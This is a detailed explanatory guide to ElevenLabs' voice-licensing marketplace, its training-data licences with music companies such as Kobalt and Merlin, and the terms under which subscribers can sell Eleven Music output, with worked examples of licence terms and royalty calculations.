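ElevenLabs asks public figures, actors and owners of characters to email its partnerships team. Anyone can also suggest a famous voice through a form, and ElevenLabs decides whether to include it. The company hasn't said how famous a person must be. At launch, it limited entry to "verified, iconic talent and IP owners", according to The A.V. Club's *Michael Caine and Liza Minnelli give AI company greenlight*. It directs people with lesser-known voices to its Voice Library. Some estates join through CMG Worldwide, an agency that manages the rights of dead celebrities.

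After a voice is accepted, someone has to choose the recordings used to clone it. The toymaker Hasbro, which licenses its characters through the marketplace, used both new studio sessions and archive material. A living singer would also benefit from recording new speech, because a label may own the old recordings and object to their use. An estate has to use existing recordings. The Decoder's *ElevenLabs opens a marketplace for iconic AI voices* reported that ElevenLabs recreated several historical voices, including Mark Twain's, from archival recordings. But no recording of Twain is known to survive, so a buyer would have been paying for his name and someone's idea of how he sounded.

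Before handing over recordings, the rights holder should agree with ElevenLabs on who controls the voice clone and what happens to it if they leave the marketplace. Otherwise, ElevenLabs could keep a working copy of the voice even after the name disappears from the catalogue.

Artists should also decide where else ElevenLabs may use their voice. Michael Caine joined the marketplace and the company's reading app, ElevenReader, on the same day. The app uses his clone to read books, articles and PDFs aloud, and he cannot realistically approve every document a listener opens. ElevenLabs also used the clone in its own demo reel, to speak in favor of new technology. An artist who wants to approve every sentence would have to rule out both uses or set separate conditions for them.

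An estate also needs to know what exclusivity covers. On the app's *Iconic Voices* web page, ElevenLabs says it has secured exclusive licences, yet it also offers marketplace voices for audiobooks. The exclusivity may apply only to reading apps. If the contract doesn't define it, an estate can't be sure it may license the same voice to a rival audiobook publisher.

### From a request to finished audio

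Suppose a coffee company wants Michael Feinstein's voice for a radio advertisement. It submits a request describing the format, purpose, audience and intended use, and ElevenLabs connects it with Feinstein or his representative. He considers the content and whether the brand suits him, and he can say no. PYMNTS's *ElevenLabs Lets Brands Rent History's Most Famous Voices* compared the process to a talent agency's and reported that ElevenLabs requires the rights holder's approval and signed terms before anyone generates audio for commercial use.

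Feinstein should ask for the script at this stage. If he approves "a coffee advertisement" without seeing the script, the company might add a health claim or a joke about a competitor, and he would have to argue afterwards that he never agreed to it. He should also ask whether the company plans to use his name or picture, because permission to use a voice doesn't necessarily include either.

If he accepts, the next step is a licence, which ElevenLabs describes as an agreement between the buyer and the rights holder. The Decoder wrote that ElevenLabs handles these agreements as an intermediary. The difference would matter if the coffee company misused the voice. Feinstein could sue the company for breaking the licence, but he would need ElevenLabs to cut off the company's access to the clone. He should get ElevenLabs to promise in writing to do that when the licence ends or when he reports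 a breach.

ElevenLabs says that the licence should define the use, territory and timeframe, but it hasn't published standard terms for any of them. For the coffee advertisement, they might look like this:

| Term | What Feinstein might agree to | What could happen if the licence leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
| Use | One 30-second radio advertisement | The company reuses the audio in online videos, shops and its phone menu |
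| Territory | Radio stations in the United States | The advertisement runs in a country where he has promised to work only for another brand |
| Duration | Six months | The company runs it for five years, ten times as long, for the same fee |
| Script changes | Fresh approval for every new line | The company treats his first approval as covering later versions |
| Language | English | The clone speaks a language in which he can't judge the result |

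The length of a licence is harder to settle for a film or a podcast, because the buyer can't easily remove a voice from something already released. A sensible licence might let the finished work stay available indefinitely but stop the buyer from generating new lines after a fixed date.

ElevenLabs has changed what it tells buyers about their rights. On 2 May 2026, it promised on an Italian version of the marketplace page, *Licenza voci leggendarie*, that every approval included commercial rights "su tutti i media" (across all media). By 24 November, it offered commercial rights "as defined in your licensing agreement" on the English page, which leaves the rights holder much freer to restrict them. For anyone who joined under the earlier wording, the broader promise may be worth checking for in their contract.

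It is also unclear who would generate the coffee advertisement. ElevenLabs tells approved buyers that they can generate the speech themselves, adjusting the delivery and trying variations. But it says that it "may facilitate the project", depending on the terms, which could mean that its own staff produce the audio. Feinstein would be safer if they did, because the coffee company would receive a finished file and no means of making more. If the coffee company generates the audio, he should be able to reject the final recording as well as the script, because a sentence that looks harmless on paper can sound sarcastic when spoken.

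Nobody knows in advance what a toy or app that talks to people will say, so a licensor can't approve a script. Hasbro instead uses "behavioural licensing", which sets rules for how a character thinks, speaks and interacts. AnimationXpress' *Hasbro launches new AI outfit Sixth Wall* reported that Hasbro uses its own system, CharacterOS, to maintain a character's personality and safety limits. A singer considering a similar project would need to name the subjects their voice clone must avoid and keep the power to suspend it.

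ElevenLabs says that some deals move quickly, but others, especially those with high-profile talent or complicated uses, may take several weeks or longer. A company with a fixed broadcast date should therefore have a backup voice. Rights holders should not let a buyer's deadline rush them into approving a project before they see the script.

### What is public about the money

The parties negotiate prices privately. ElevenLabs has not disclosed a rate, a minimum fee or the share it keeps, and it gave no figures in its launch announcements or on the marketplace page. It also did not say whether Caine or anyone else was paid to join.

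In those announcements, and in later ones about Stan Lee and Hasbro, ElevenLabs named the people and companies supplying voices but no customer that had licensed one. Advertisers often keep such fees confidential, so the marketplace may well have made sales, but an artist has no published deal to use as a comparison.

The missing percentage could greatly change what a rights holder receives. Suppose a buyer pays $50,000 for an estate's voice, and take some invented percentages. If ElevenLabs kept 20% and the estate's agent took 10% of the remainder, the estate would receive $36,000. If ElevenLabs took no commission and instead charged the buyer for the software, the estate would receive $45,000 after the agent's 10%. Either model would fit what ElevenLabs has said. A rights holder should find out which one applies, and whether the buyer's fee includes the cost of generating the audio.

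A manager could also ask how many requests comparable voices have received, how many led to paid licences and what the typical fee was. If ElevenLabs won't answer, the manager could ask for a guaranteed payment for joining, because a famous name helps advertise the marketplace even if nobody licenses the voice.

Fees might also fall. Jon Accarrino, a media executive, predicted in *ElevenLabs Launches AI Voice Licensing Marketplace* that the chance to charge premium prices would be brief. He put the cost of a synthetic voice at pennies per use, compared with hundreds or thousands of dollars for a session with a human actor, and expected competitors to undercut ElevenLabs. That argument is weaker for Caine than for ElevenLabs, because advertisers still need his permission to use his voice, and he can charge for it even if cloning software gets cheaper. A bigger catalogue is a greater threat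 to his fees, because an advertiser who wants a distinguished British actor can now also approach the estates of Roger Moore and Laurence Olivier.

A more immediate problem is that working voice actors now compete for some jobs with the licensed voices of celebrities and historical figures, as PYMNTS pointed out. Accarrino reported that in July 2025 Saga Communications replaced the voiceover performers at all 113 of its radio stations with AI voices. Most of the album's acts are not in the catalogue, so any of them who record jingles or narration could lose work to synthetic voices without earning anything from the marketplace.

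### The catalogue since November 2025

ElevenLabs licensed dead performers' voices well before it opened the marketplace. In July 2024 it announced agreements with the estates of Judy Garland, James Dean, Burt Reynolds and Laurence Olivier, as Tubefilter's *Want Burt Reynolds to read you a story?* (2024) reported. Those agreements were for the reading app, while the marketplace allowed other companies to request voices for their own projects.

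| Date | Catalogue | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November 2025 | 28 people | Launch |
| 2 May 2026 | 23 people | 13 launch voices gone and eight new ones, including Feinstein, David Hasselhoff and Albert Einstein |
| 24 November 2026 | 26 people and 13 Hasbro characters | Einstein gone; Bing Crosby, Celia Cruz, Roger Moore, Stan Lee and the Hasbro characters added |

Nearly half of the launch voices had therefore gone within six months. They included all eight athletes, among them Babe Ruth and Rocky Marciano, as well as Twain, Alan Turing and Amelia Earhart. PYMNTS still named Twain and Earhart as available after Stan Lee joined in May, though neither appears in the May or November catalogue. ElevenLabs doesn't explain the removals on the marketplace page. A buyer planning a long campaign should check that its licence would continue if the voice left the catalogue.

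Minnelli was already missing from the catalogue by 2 May and still missing on 26 November. Her mother, Judy Garland, was listed on both dates. The lists don't show who ended Minnelli's participation or why. A person missing from the catalogue may also still be working with ElevenLabs. Reynolds, for example, is missing from the November catalogue but still appears on the reading app's page.

The marketplace has attracted few living people. The A.V. Club counted four at the launch: Caine, Minnelli, Art Garfunkel and the Olympic athlete Al Joyner. In November 2026 there were again four: Caine, Garfunkel, Feinstein and Hasselhoff. Of these, only Garfunkel and Feinstein also made tracks for the album, so they are the obvious people for a singer to ask about both offers.

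Most of the growth since May has come from estates and characters. ElevenLabs announced its agreement with Stan Lee Universe, which owns the comic-book writer's voice and likeness, on 27 May 2026, according to CFJC Today's *ElevenLabs Licenses Stan Lee’s Voice, Likeness For AI Commercial Use* (2026). Lee's voice joined the marketplace under the usual approval process, while his likeness appears in picture templates that the public may use only for personal, non-commercial purposes. Other artists could copy this arrangement to give fans one right without giving them the others.

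Hasbro followed a week later with Sixth Wall, a unit to license AI versions of its characters. Axios' *Hasbro to license AI versions of Mr. Potato Head, other characters* (2026) reported that 11 characters would be available at first, while TheWrap's *Hasbro Launches AI Studio Sixth Wall for Authorized Character Licensing and Experiences* put the number at 12. By November, 13 characters were available.

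With these characters, the performer and the rights holder are different parties. Frank Welker has voiced Megatron, the villain of Transformers, since 1984, and ElevenLabs went back to original actors like him for the Transformers voices. But Hasbro owns Megatron and reviews every deal. ElevenLabs doesn't mention a veto for the actors. AnimationXpress wrote that Sixth Wall has a "talent participation model" that pays performers, but gave no amounts. A singer who voices a virtual act that someone else owns could be in Welker's position, and would need to secure payment and any right of refusal in the contract with that owner.

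### What the marketplace offers singers

In January ElevenLabs said that talent could license their "voice, style, or musical identity", but by November the only product on display was speech, and the suggested uses didn't include songs. The company still invited buyers to license "AI voices and IP", so a rights holder might be able to negotiate a broader license privately.

ElevenLabs promotes its singers for their singing, praising Garfunkel's "angelic tenor" and calling Cruz the "Queen of Salsa", though the voice clones that buyers can request are for speech. A shop could license Crosby's voice to wish its customers a merry Christmas. If it wanted the voice to sing "White Christmas", the text-to-speech offer might not cover the performance, and the shop would also need a licence for Irving Berlin's composition.

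A speech-only licence may suit some singers. Garfunkel can let a company use his voice for a documentary without allowing new songs that compete with his records. Demand is weaker, though, because advertisers usually pay for a voice the public will recognise. Caine and Hasselhoff have recognisable speaking voices, but many singers are much less recognisable when they speak.

"Style" and "musical identity" are harder to price because ElevenLabs hasn't defined them. Copyright doesn't protect a style, so a buyer can commission music in a similar style without paying the artist. The artist can sell the use of their name, their cooperation and perhaps recordings for training a model. A contract that grants rights in a "musical identity" without defining it might include all of these, so the artist should have each one listed separately.

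The closest thing to a music licence so far came with the Stan Lee agreement, although Lee wasn't a musician. ElevenLabs released two "Finetunes", "Superhero Swells inspired by Stan Lee" and "Retro Hero Fanfare inspired by Stan Lee", which it describes as music filters. Users apply them when generating music in ElevenLabs' music tool, outside the marketplace's request process. The filters don't reproduce Lee's voice. ElevenLabs hasn't said whether Stan Lee Universe earns anything each time someone uses one.

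Any ElevenLabs user can apply the filters with "no additional approval required". That may be harmless for superhero fanfares, but a singer who licensed a style on the same terms would give up the marketplace's main attraction, the right to refuse projects. Thousands of users could make songs under the singer's name, including songs for causes the singer opposes. A singer offered such a deal should ask for payment based on use, limits on what users may make and a way to withdraw the filter.

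Singers signed to Universal Music Group may eventually have another way to license their singing voices, through the fan platform that Universal and ElevenLabs announced in September. The platform was still in development at the time, and neither company said that the marketplace's project-by-project approval would apply to it.

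## Licensing existing songs to train the model

When a publisher, distributor or label licenses a catalogue to ElevenLabs for training, it passes on the income to participating artists, whether or not they use Eleven Music. Reporters obtained the payment formula for one of these deals in August 2025. Artists can't use it to predict their payments because ElevenLabs hasn't disclosed the total to be shared.

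During training, software analyses a large collection of music and adjusts the model until it can generate new tracks with similar patterns. A generated track may draw on thousands of songs, and it is hard to tell how much each one contributed. Because there is no equivalent of a play count to base payments on, the known formula pays artists for having songs in the collection.

### Kobalt and Merlin

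In August 2025, ElevenLabs announced agreements with Kobalt, a publisher that handles more than a million compositions, and Merlin, whose independent labels and distributors have about 15% of the recorded music market, according to the ElevenLabs press release. ElevenLabs needed both because each track has two copyrights, one in the composition and one in the recording.

A song qualifies only if Kobalt controls all the mechanical rights in the composition (the rights to copy it) and Merlin has cleared the recording. Music Business Worldwide's *Kobalt’s AI deal with Suno rival ElevenLabs guarantees publishing ‘parity’* quotes this rule from a note to clients by Kobalt's chief executive, Laurent Hubert. The rule would exclude many songs. If Emily Falvey were a Kobalt writer and co-wrote a song with another publisher's writer, it wouldn't qualify, because Kobalt would control only part of it.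 Art Garfunkel's recording of "Bridge over Troubled Water" wouldn't qualify either, because Columbia, which released it, belongs to Sony, and Merlin represents independents. Hubert called the arrangement a "pilot" and said that recordings from ElevenLabs' other licensed partners could qualify later.

Kobalt's songwriters have to opt in, so those who ignore the offer should be left out. Merlin's deals are also opt-in, but the members who opt in are labels and distributors. Depending on the contract, a label that owns an artist's recordings may be able to agree without asking the artist.

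Kobalt's licence is worldwide and lasts two years, according to a Billboard report that Radio X reposted. If the term began when ElevenLabs announced the deal, it will end in August 2027, and a songwriter who joined in December 2026 would have about eight months left. Neither company has said what happens to the model afterwards. The end of the licence won't remove what the model learned from a song, so ElevenLabs could keep selling music from a model trained on a songwriter's work after they leave.

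A rights holder with enough leverage can prevent that. Constantin (2026) reported in *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* that Suno will retire all its earlier models, as it agreed to do when it settled with Warner Music in November 2025. A songwriter could ask Kobalt whether ElevenLabs made a similar commitment.

In an email to its songwriters, Kobalt described a "production music library", meaning stock music for brands, studios and online videos, and said it wasn't meant to replace the traditional uses of their songs. ElevenLabs has since opened ElevenMusic, where the public can stream and remix tracks. Permission to train a model for background music may not cover that service, so the purpose stated in the licence also needs checking.

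A screen composer like Demitri Leiros competes with stock music. Refusing to license his work wouldn't remove that competition, because ElevenLabs launched its first model without Kobalt's or Merlin's catalogue.

### Dividing the royalty pool

Kobalt's participants share a royalty pool in proportion to how many of their works ElevenLabs used for training. The shares are then "weighted using digital proxies". A source told Billboard that these are measures of a song's popularity on other platforms, but wouldn't specify the measures.

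Compositions and recordings each get roughly half of the royalties. In streaming, compositions get only about a quarter, so the equal split is a real gain for songwriters. The calculation for one of them is:

*payment = money for compositions × (the songwriter's weighted songs ÷ everyone's weighted songs)*

Suppose the pool for a year is $1 million, which leaves $500,000 for compositions. An ordinary song has a weight of 1 and a popular one has a weight of 5. If the weights of all participating songs add up to 50,000 points, each point is worth $10. All these numbers are assumptions.

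| Participant | Songs | Weight per song | Points | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Songwriter with ordinary songs | 20 | 1 | 20 | $200 |
| Songwriter with popular songs | 20 | 5 | 100 | $1,000 |
| Everyone else | Many | Varies | 49,880 | $498,800 |

Kobalt would deduct any commission due under its contract with the songwriter. If the first songwriter also owned the recordings, they might receive another $200 through a Merlin member, since Billboard's source said Merlin's payment structure was similar. Merlin would deduct its 1.5% fee ($3), and the distributor might also keep a share.

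The songwriter in this example knows how many songs they submitted, but not the size of the pool, the weights or the total number of points. The same 20 ordinary songs would earn $4 from a $200,000 pool with 500,000 points, or $10,000 from a $10 million pool with 10,000 points.

ElevenLabs' total revenue doesn't narrow the range much. Music Business Worldwide reported that the company passed $500 million in annual recurring revenue in May 2026, but ElevenLabs hasn't said how much of that comes from music or what proportion goes into the pool. It also isn't clear which sales count toward the pool. For example, Splice, which sells sounds and tools to producers, agreed in May to build ElevenLabs' music models into several of its products, according to AI Musicpreneur. Kobalt's songwriters may or may not share in what Splice pays.

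More participants could mean less for each. If the total rose to 100,000 points and the pool stayed at $1 million, the $200 would fall to $100. A manager has reason to ask whether later licensors draw on the same pool, and to ask for a past statement showing what Kobalt has paid per song, which would be more useful than the formula.

Kobalt also obtained a most-favoured-nation clause, which automatically gives it any better terms that a record company negotiates with ElevenLabs. The clause doesn't guarantee a minimum payment.

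### Safeguards against copying

Kobalt told its songwriters that generated tracks would contain no "identifiable soundalikes", lyrics, song titles, or names of artists, songwriters or companies. The ban on lyrics presumably means lyrics from existing songs, since Eleven Music generates songs with words. An outside company that both sides approve is supposed to detect and block copyrighted material in the output.

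Kobalt's list also included watermarking, which hides a signal in the audio, and fingerprinting, which identifies a track by its sound. But ElevenLabs' *Music Terms* (2026), last updated on 9 October, don't guarantee that any track carries a watermark, and they make customers responsible for checking that a track is clear to use.

ElevenLabs' contract with Kobalt may still require a watermark. But if some tracks are released without one, Kobalt will find it harder to trace them on other services. A songwriter could ask how many matches the outside company has found, which would show whether the blocking works.

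### Believe and Universal

Much less is public about the licence that Believe, TuneCore's owner, confirmed in April 2026. Music Business Worldwide's *Believe and TuneCore are blocking distribution of Generative AI tracks* doesn't give the payment terms, the duration or how artists consent. Believe's chief executive, Denis Ladegaillerie, said that AI platforms need to "compensate artists fairly for training". An artist could quote that statement in a negotiation, although it doesn't specify a rate.

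Believe gave more detail about its agreement with Suno in September. Believe (2026) announced that music from "participating" artists and labels would go into Suno's new models and that artists who consented would receive compensation. Its agreement with ElevenLabs may well work the same way, though neither Believe nor ElevenLabs has published such a rule.

Some artists may already have given permission for AI training. Believe's October 2025 distribution agreement lets the company license music to "research, train, develop and test" generative AI models, according to AI Musicpreneur's (2026) summary of a Billboard investigation. Artists with Believe may want to read their contracts now, because they may never receive an opt-in offer if the company thinks it already has their consent.

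The multi-year September 2026 agreement with Universal Music Group includes the fan remix platform and AI audio products that the two companies will develop for artists and songwriters. The platform will be separate from ElevenMusic and from the service that supplies ElevenLabs' music models to businesses. In their announcement, the companies described a platform "built on licensed music", but they didn't say that ElevenLabs would train Eleven Music on Universal's catalogue.

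A Universal artist therefore can't assume that Kobalt's formula applies. The platform can record which song a fan remixes, so the companies could pay for each remix or play, but they haven't said whether they will.

"Participating artists" suggests that Universal won't put its whole catalogue on the platform automatically. The Next Web's *ElevenLabs signs its first major-label deal* took the phrase to mean artists and songwriters who opt in. The companies didn't explain who has to agree when a song has several writers, whether one refusal would keep the song off the platform, or whether a singer could allow remixes but refuse the vocal features.

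The announcement named no artists and gave no launch date or financial terms. Staniszewski promised only that artists and songwriters would be "fairly compensated". The Next Web pointed out that it is also unknown who will own what a fan makes and whether the fan can upload it to a streaming service. An artist would want to know both before agreeing, since a remix that stays on the platform is much less likely to compete with the original.

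Universal's terms also matter to Kobalt's songwriters. If Universal negotiated a better rate, the most-favoured-nation clause might raise Kobalt's rate, unless the clause applies only to Eleven Music and not to the new platform.

ElevenLabs does not appear to have announced another catalogue licence by early December 2026. Sony and Warner, the other two major music companies, still had no publicly announced deal with ElevenLabs.

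### Is the model "fully licensed"?

ElevenLabs' staff have said several times that its music model is licensed. Sophia Noel gave NBC News that assurance in January, and in April the company's music strategy lead, Derek Cournoyer, referred to "our fully licensed music model" in comments that Music Business Worldwide published. Pulse 2.0's *ElevenLabs Introduces Music v2 With Advanced Genre Switching* reports that the company made the same claim about its next model, Music v2. All of these claims come from the company, even where news outlets repeated them.

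Some outside evidence supports them. By August 2025, ElevenLabs had licences from the distributor LANDR and from SourceAudio, which hosts millions of songs for use in film and advertising. Music Business Worldwide understood that ElevenLabs trained the basic version of Eleven Music on production music. That is a plausible way to build a licensed model, because one production library can often license both the compositions and the recordings for thousands of tracks.

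ElevenLabs' deals with other music companies are also some evidence that it licensed its training data. Believe blocks tracks from generators it considers unlicensed, but it signed with ElevenLabs. Universal also signed, while still suing Suno over alleged copyright infringement. Both had good reason to ask where the training data came from, but they also had commercial reasons to make a deal, and neither has published an audit.

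There is no public list of the training songs or datasets for an artist to check. California has required developers of certain generative AI systems to publish information about their training data since 1 January 2026, according to Weil's *AI Transparency Data Disclosures* (2025). In June, ElevenLabs' *AI Transparency* page named outside AI suppliers, including Google and OpenAI, but gave no information about music data. ElevenLabs may have published a disclosure elsewhere, so an artist's lawyer should ask for it.

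Even if the claim is completely true, it means only that someone with the necessary rights gave permission. A composer who sold tracks outright to a production library ten years ago may have no say and receive no money when the library licenses those tracks for training.

It is also unclear which songs were used to train which model. In August 2025, ElevenLabs said that Kobalt's and Merlin's artists would take part in a later model called Eleven Music Pro, due in the "coming months". It released Music v2 on 26 May 2026 and announced Music v2.5 on 11 September (Mulliner, 2026). Neither has "Pro" in its name, but either could be the promised model under a different name. Songwriters who opted in have reason to find out, because their royalties may depend on that model's release or sales.

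The album came out before Music v2 and two months after ElevenLabs updated its *Eleven Music v1 Terms* (2025), so the artists probably used a version of v1, which may have been trained mostly on production music. In the album announcement, ElevenLabs cited its partnerships with Kobalt and Merlin as evidence of its "commitment to responsible AI development in music", but those partnerships may have contributed nothing to the album's sound.

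ElevenLabs didn't say whether it had trained the model on the album artists' songs. If its licensing claim is true, Garfunkel's Columbia recordings can't have been in the data, because ElevenLabs signed its first major-label deal eight months after the album's release. Songs by any of the thirteen acts that release music independently could have entered the data through a library or distributor, but there is no public evidence that they did.

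### Rival licensing deals

Suno has been somewhat more open about its data. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* quotes Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, on the v6 models released in September 2026. Suno trained them on licensed Warner music and its users' data, and drew on what it had learned from its earlier models. At the time, it was adding music from BMG and from participating Believe and TuneCore artists. Brody also confirmed to the press that the training data included no Universal or Sony recordings.

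Brody said Suno's agreements share revenue with rights holders, but he wouldn't disclose the terms. An artist with Believe could therefore get offers involving both Suno and ElevenLabs without a published rate for either.

LANDR publishes the share of revenue it pays artists. Those in its Fair Trade AI programme, which licenses their music to AI companies, receive 25% of net licensing revenue, up from 20%, according to Sound On Sound's *LANDR expand Fair Trade AI programme*. LANDR divides the money based on each artist's contribution to the dataset. If an AI company's payment came to $1 million after deductions, artists would share $250,000. If the dataset held 50,000 songs, all counted equally, an artist with 20 of them would receive $100.

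LANDR's rate is still a percentage of an unknown amount, since it doesn't show what AI companies pay or what LANDR deducts first. But LANDR also set aside $1 million for advances to qualifying artists, which it recovers from their later licensing income. An advance gives artists a known amount to consider before opting in, and Kobalt's songwriters could ask for one too.

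## Selling music made with Eleven Music

Anyone can subscribe to Eleven Music and sell the songs they make with it, without a publisher, a label or an invitation from ElevenLabs. Subscribers get standard terms, which are narrower than the "full authorship and commercial rights" that the company promised the album's artists. ElevenLabs advertises the songs as "cleared for commercial use", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Having paid $11M to voice creators to date, ElevenLabs launches Music Marketplace*. But the uses it allows depend on the subscriber's plan, and no plan sold to the public covers a film or a television series.

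### What each plan allows

When the album came out in January 2026, the terms in force dated from 25 November 2025. The version of 9 October 2026 is considerably looser. Customers can sign up for the plans from Free to Business on the website, while Enterprise customers negotiate.

| Plan | Release on streaming services | Advertising, film and TV in January | Advertising, film and TV in October | Credit to ElevenLabs | Music libraries |
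|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | No | None | Advertising, but not on TV or radio; no film or TV | Required | No |
| Starter | No | None | Same as Free | Required in January only | No |
| Creator | Yes | None | Same as Free | Required in January only | No |
| Pro | Yes | None | Same as Free | Required in January only | No |
| Scale and Business | Yes | Online advertising only | Same as Free | Required in January only | No |
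| Enterprise | Negotiable in January, yes in October | Negotiable | Everything on the full music plan; no film, TV or radio on the "Lite" plan | Negotiable in January, not required in October | Negotiable |

In January, "cleared for commercial use" overstated what the cheaper plans allowed. A Creator subscriber could put a song on Spotify but not in a podcast or an advertisement. ElevenLabs also barred physical copies, such as vinyl records, on every plan up to Business. If Emily Falvey had made her album track as an ordinary subscriber, she would have had to add a credit such as "Created in collaboration with ElevenLabs", at least as prominent as the text around it.

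The earliest terms were stricter still. In August 2025, ElevenLabs didn't let paying subscribers use their songs at "high-traffic public events", and gave concerts as an example. By October 2026, it allowed all online and offline commercial use except in film, TV, radio and larger video games. Falvey could now sell the vinyl, play the track on stage and license it for an online advertisement, without crediting ElevenLabs.

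The company's own description has become more accurate too. White (2026), in *ElevenMusic vs. music in ElevenCreative*, a guide on the ElevenLabs website, calls the music "licensed for nearly all commercial use cases". That is fair for a business that needs background music but less reassuring for a musician, because a single film or television placement can pay more than years of streaming. Demitri Leiros would need the full Enterprise music plan to license his instrumental to a film on standard terms, and ElevenLabs doesn't publish a price for that plan.

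ElevenLabs doesn't define "radio". The exception may cover only advertisements and programme music, but read literally, it would also stop a subscriber from sending a song to a local station. The August 2025 terms barred live radio broadcasts as well as radio advertisements, so a musician who hopes for airplay would be safer asking ElevenLabs for a written answer.

ElevenLabs allows a subscriber's music in an "indie game", meaning one that has earned less than $500,000 in total, from a company whose games earned less than $1 million in its last financial year. If the game exceeds those limits, the developer has 60 days to get a suitable plan or stop using the music, although copies already distributed can keep it. A composer hired for a small game has reason to warn the developer that success could force a change of soundtrack.

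A few other conditions could catch a musician out:

- **The Free plan allows commercial use but no downloads.** The subscriber has permission to use a song in an advertisement but no authorised way to get the file.
- **Creator and Pro are for individuals only.** A musician who works through a company needs Scale, and ElevenLabs can take away the songs of someone on the wrong plan.
- **The better audio files start at Pro.** Creator subscribers can release songs on Spotify, but they can't download the lossless version that a distributor may ask for.
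- **Creator subscribers can generate much less than before.** Their monthly limit fell from 250 minutes to 62, or from about 83 three-minute drafts to 20.

Upgrading extends the new plan's rights to every song already in the account. Someone who makes a track on the Free plan can move to Creator and release it, if they haven't deleted it. After a downgrade, each song keeps the rights of the plan the subscriber made it on. It makes sense to save a dated receipt and a copy of the terms with each release.

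ElevenLabs can also change the terms. It promises 30 days' notice before materially reducing subscribers' rights, unless it is responding to a legal or safety problem. Changes apply "prospectively", but the company doesn't explain whether that protects songs already on sale or only income already earned. So far, its changes to commercial rights have mostly favoured musicians.

The right to release a song on streaming services is also worth less if a service limits what it pays for the song. In December 2026, YouTube stopped paying a share of its subscription income for songs made entirely by AI, as Constantin (2026) reported in *YouTube says AI music was ‘pulling money away from human artists’*. A song made from a prompt alone would therefore earn only advertising money from YouTube. Musicians who use AI to help write or produce a song keep both kinds of income, so Falvey's track should qualify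 for both.

YouTube identifies fully generated songs partly from what uploaders disclose, and ElevenLabs requires its subscribers to follow each service's disclosure rules. A subscriber who doesn't disclose that a song is fully generated, in order to protect the income, could break both companies' rules. Music executives have pushed Spotify to make the same change, so relying on fully generated songs for a living is risky.

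### Who carries the risk

Under the October terms, subscribers keep all rights in their output "as between you and ElevenLabs". Like the promise to the album's artists, this binds only ElevenLabs and doesn't give a song a copyright.

Sophia Noel of ElevenLabs could say that users own their music "entirely" even though the company restricts what they do with it, because the restrictions come from the subscriber's contract. That contract doesn't bind anyone else. If a track has no human author, a filmmaker who finds it on Spotify might be free to use it in a film, while the subscriber who generated it would need an Enterprise plan to do the same.

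The Decoder pointed out that another user could get a near-identical track. This also makes an exclusive licence hard to sell. If a shoe company pays a musician for exclusive use of a generated instrumental, the musician can promise not to license it to anyone else, but can't promise that a competitor won't generate something almost identical.

The most worrying clause for a working musician requires subscribers to guarantee that their use of the output won't violate anyone's rights. ElevenLabs also leaves them to check the output before releasing it. If a generated chorus resembled an existing hit, the hit's owner could sue the musician, and ElevenLabs could cite that guarantee.

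The filter that Kobalt described to its songwriters should make such a match less likely, but the musician still carries the risk if it fails. An audio recognition app can catch a copied recording but may miss a copied melody in a new arrangement. It could be worth paying a musicologist to compare the tune with existing songs before an expensive advertising campaign. It wouldn't be worth it for a track that might earn $50, so most sellers will probably take the chance.

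### Selling through the Music Marketplace

After a seller uploads a track to the Music Marketplace, ElevenLabs controls almost every commercial decision about it. The contract is ElevenLabs' *Music Marketplace Addendum* (2026), dated 28 February, which adds to the seller's ordinary agreement with the company.

If Patrick Patrikios, one of the first sellers, publishes an instrumental, he allows ElevenLabs to host, promote and license it to others. He keeps his rights in the track, and the addendum doesn't make the arrangement exclusive, so he could also release it on Spotify through his own distributor.

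ElevenLabs then sets the price "at our discretion". Patrikios can't hold out for more because he has written hits, or offer a discount to a regular client. Buyers choose one of three licences, which ElevenLabs' *Music Marketplace*, a page of its documentation, sets out:

| Licence | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Social Media | The buyer's own videos, podcasts and personal websites, including videos that earn money |
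| Paid Marketing | Advertisements, client projects and commercial products |
| Offline | Live events, trade shows, and playback in shops and other venues |

Using the music in film, television, video streaming services, radio or large games requires a custom agreement with ElevenLabs' sales team. The addendum appears to let ElevenLabs make such a deal for Patrikios's track, because he has authorised the company to sublicense the music and set the terms of use. ElevenLabs doesn't say whether he could refuse a particular film, or whether he would get his usual percentage of a negotiated fee.

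ElevenLabs decides how to calculate the seller's reward and can change the method at any time. It gives the buyer's subscription tier and the number of credits the track costs as examples of factors it might consider. Credits are the units that subscribers spend on ElevenLabs' services, and their cash value can vary between plans. If a track cost 10,000 credits, one buyer might have paid $10 for them and another $6. If ElevenLabs values credits at what each buyer paid, a 25% share would be $2.50 from the first sale and $1.50 from the second.

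Patrikios also gives up any other royalties from ElevenLabs and the buyers for the track's use when he uploads it. This matters most with the Offline licence. Shops and venues normally pay collecting societies for the music they play, and the societies pass some of that money on to songwriters. Under the addendum, Patrikios accepts ElevenLabs' reward instead. He may not be able to waive those rights if he has already assigned them to a society. A songwriter who belongs to one should check with it before publishing anything.

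Patrikios can delete the track at any time, and ElevenLabs will stop selling it, but people who have already bought a licence can keep using the music. That is reasonable for a buyer who has built a video around it, but it makes an early sale hard to undo. If an advertiser later offered Patrikios a large fee for exclusive use, he would have to say that an unknown number of earlier buyers still had the track.

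It isn't clear how long those earlier licences last. In the addendum, ElevenLabs grants the licence for as long as the buyer is allowed to use the marketplace. But in its documentation, it tells buyers they can keep using a purchased track after their subscription ends, though they can't make new downloads or remixes. A seller should assume the licence is permanent.

ElevenLabs can remove any track without notice. It also limits sellers to five uploads a day and one variation of each track, according to ElevenLabs' *How do creators earn money on Music Marketplace?*. The upload limit should slow anyone trying to flood the shop with generated music, though one seller could still add 1,825 tracks in a year.

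A seller who dislikes these terms has few other outlets for stock music. Subscribers on the ordinary plans can't contribute their output to a "music library" unless ElevenLabs agrees in writing. The company defines a music library as any collection that other people can use, license or download, which appears to rule out rival stock music sites. Subscribers can still release songs on Spotify and probably license one directly to an advertiser.

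### What one sale pays

Sellers initially receive 25% of the purchase price. ElevenLabs gives that figure in its documentation and help pages, and adds that the share will increase for "active users over time". It doesn't define an active user or say how high the share can go. The addendum contains no percentage, so a seller who relied on the 25% would have trouble holding the company to it.

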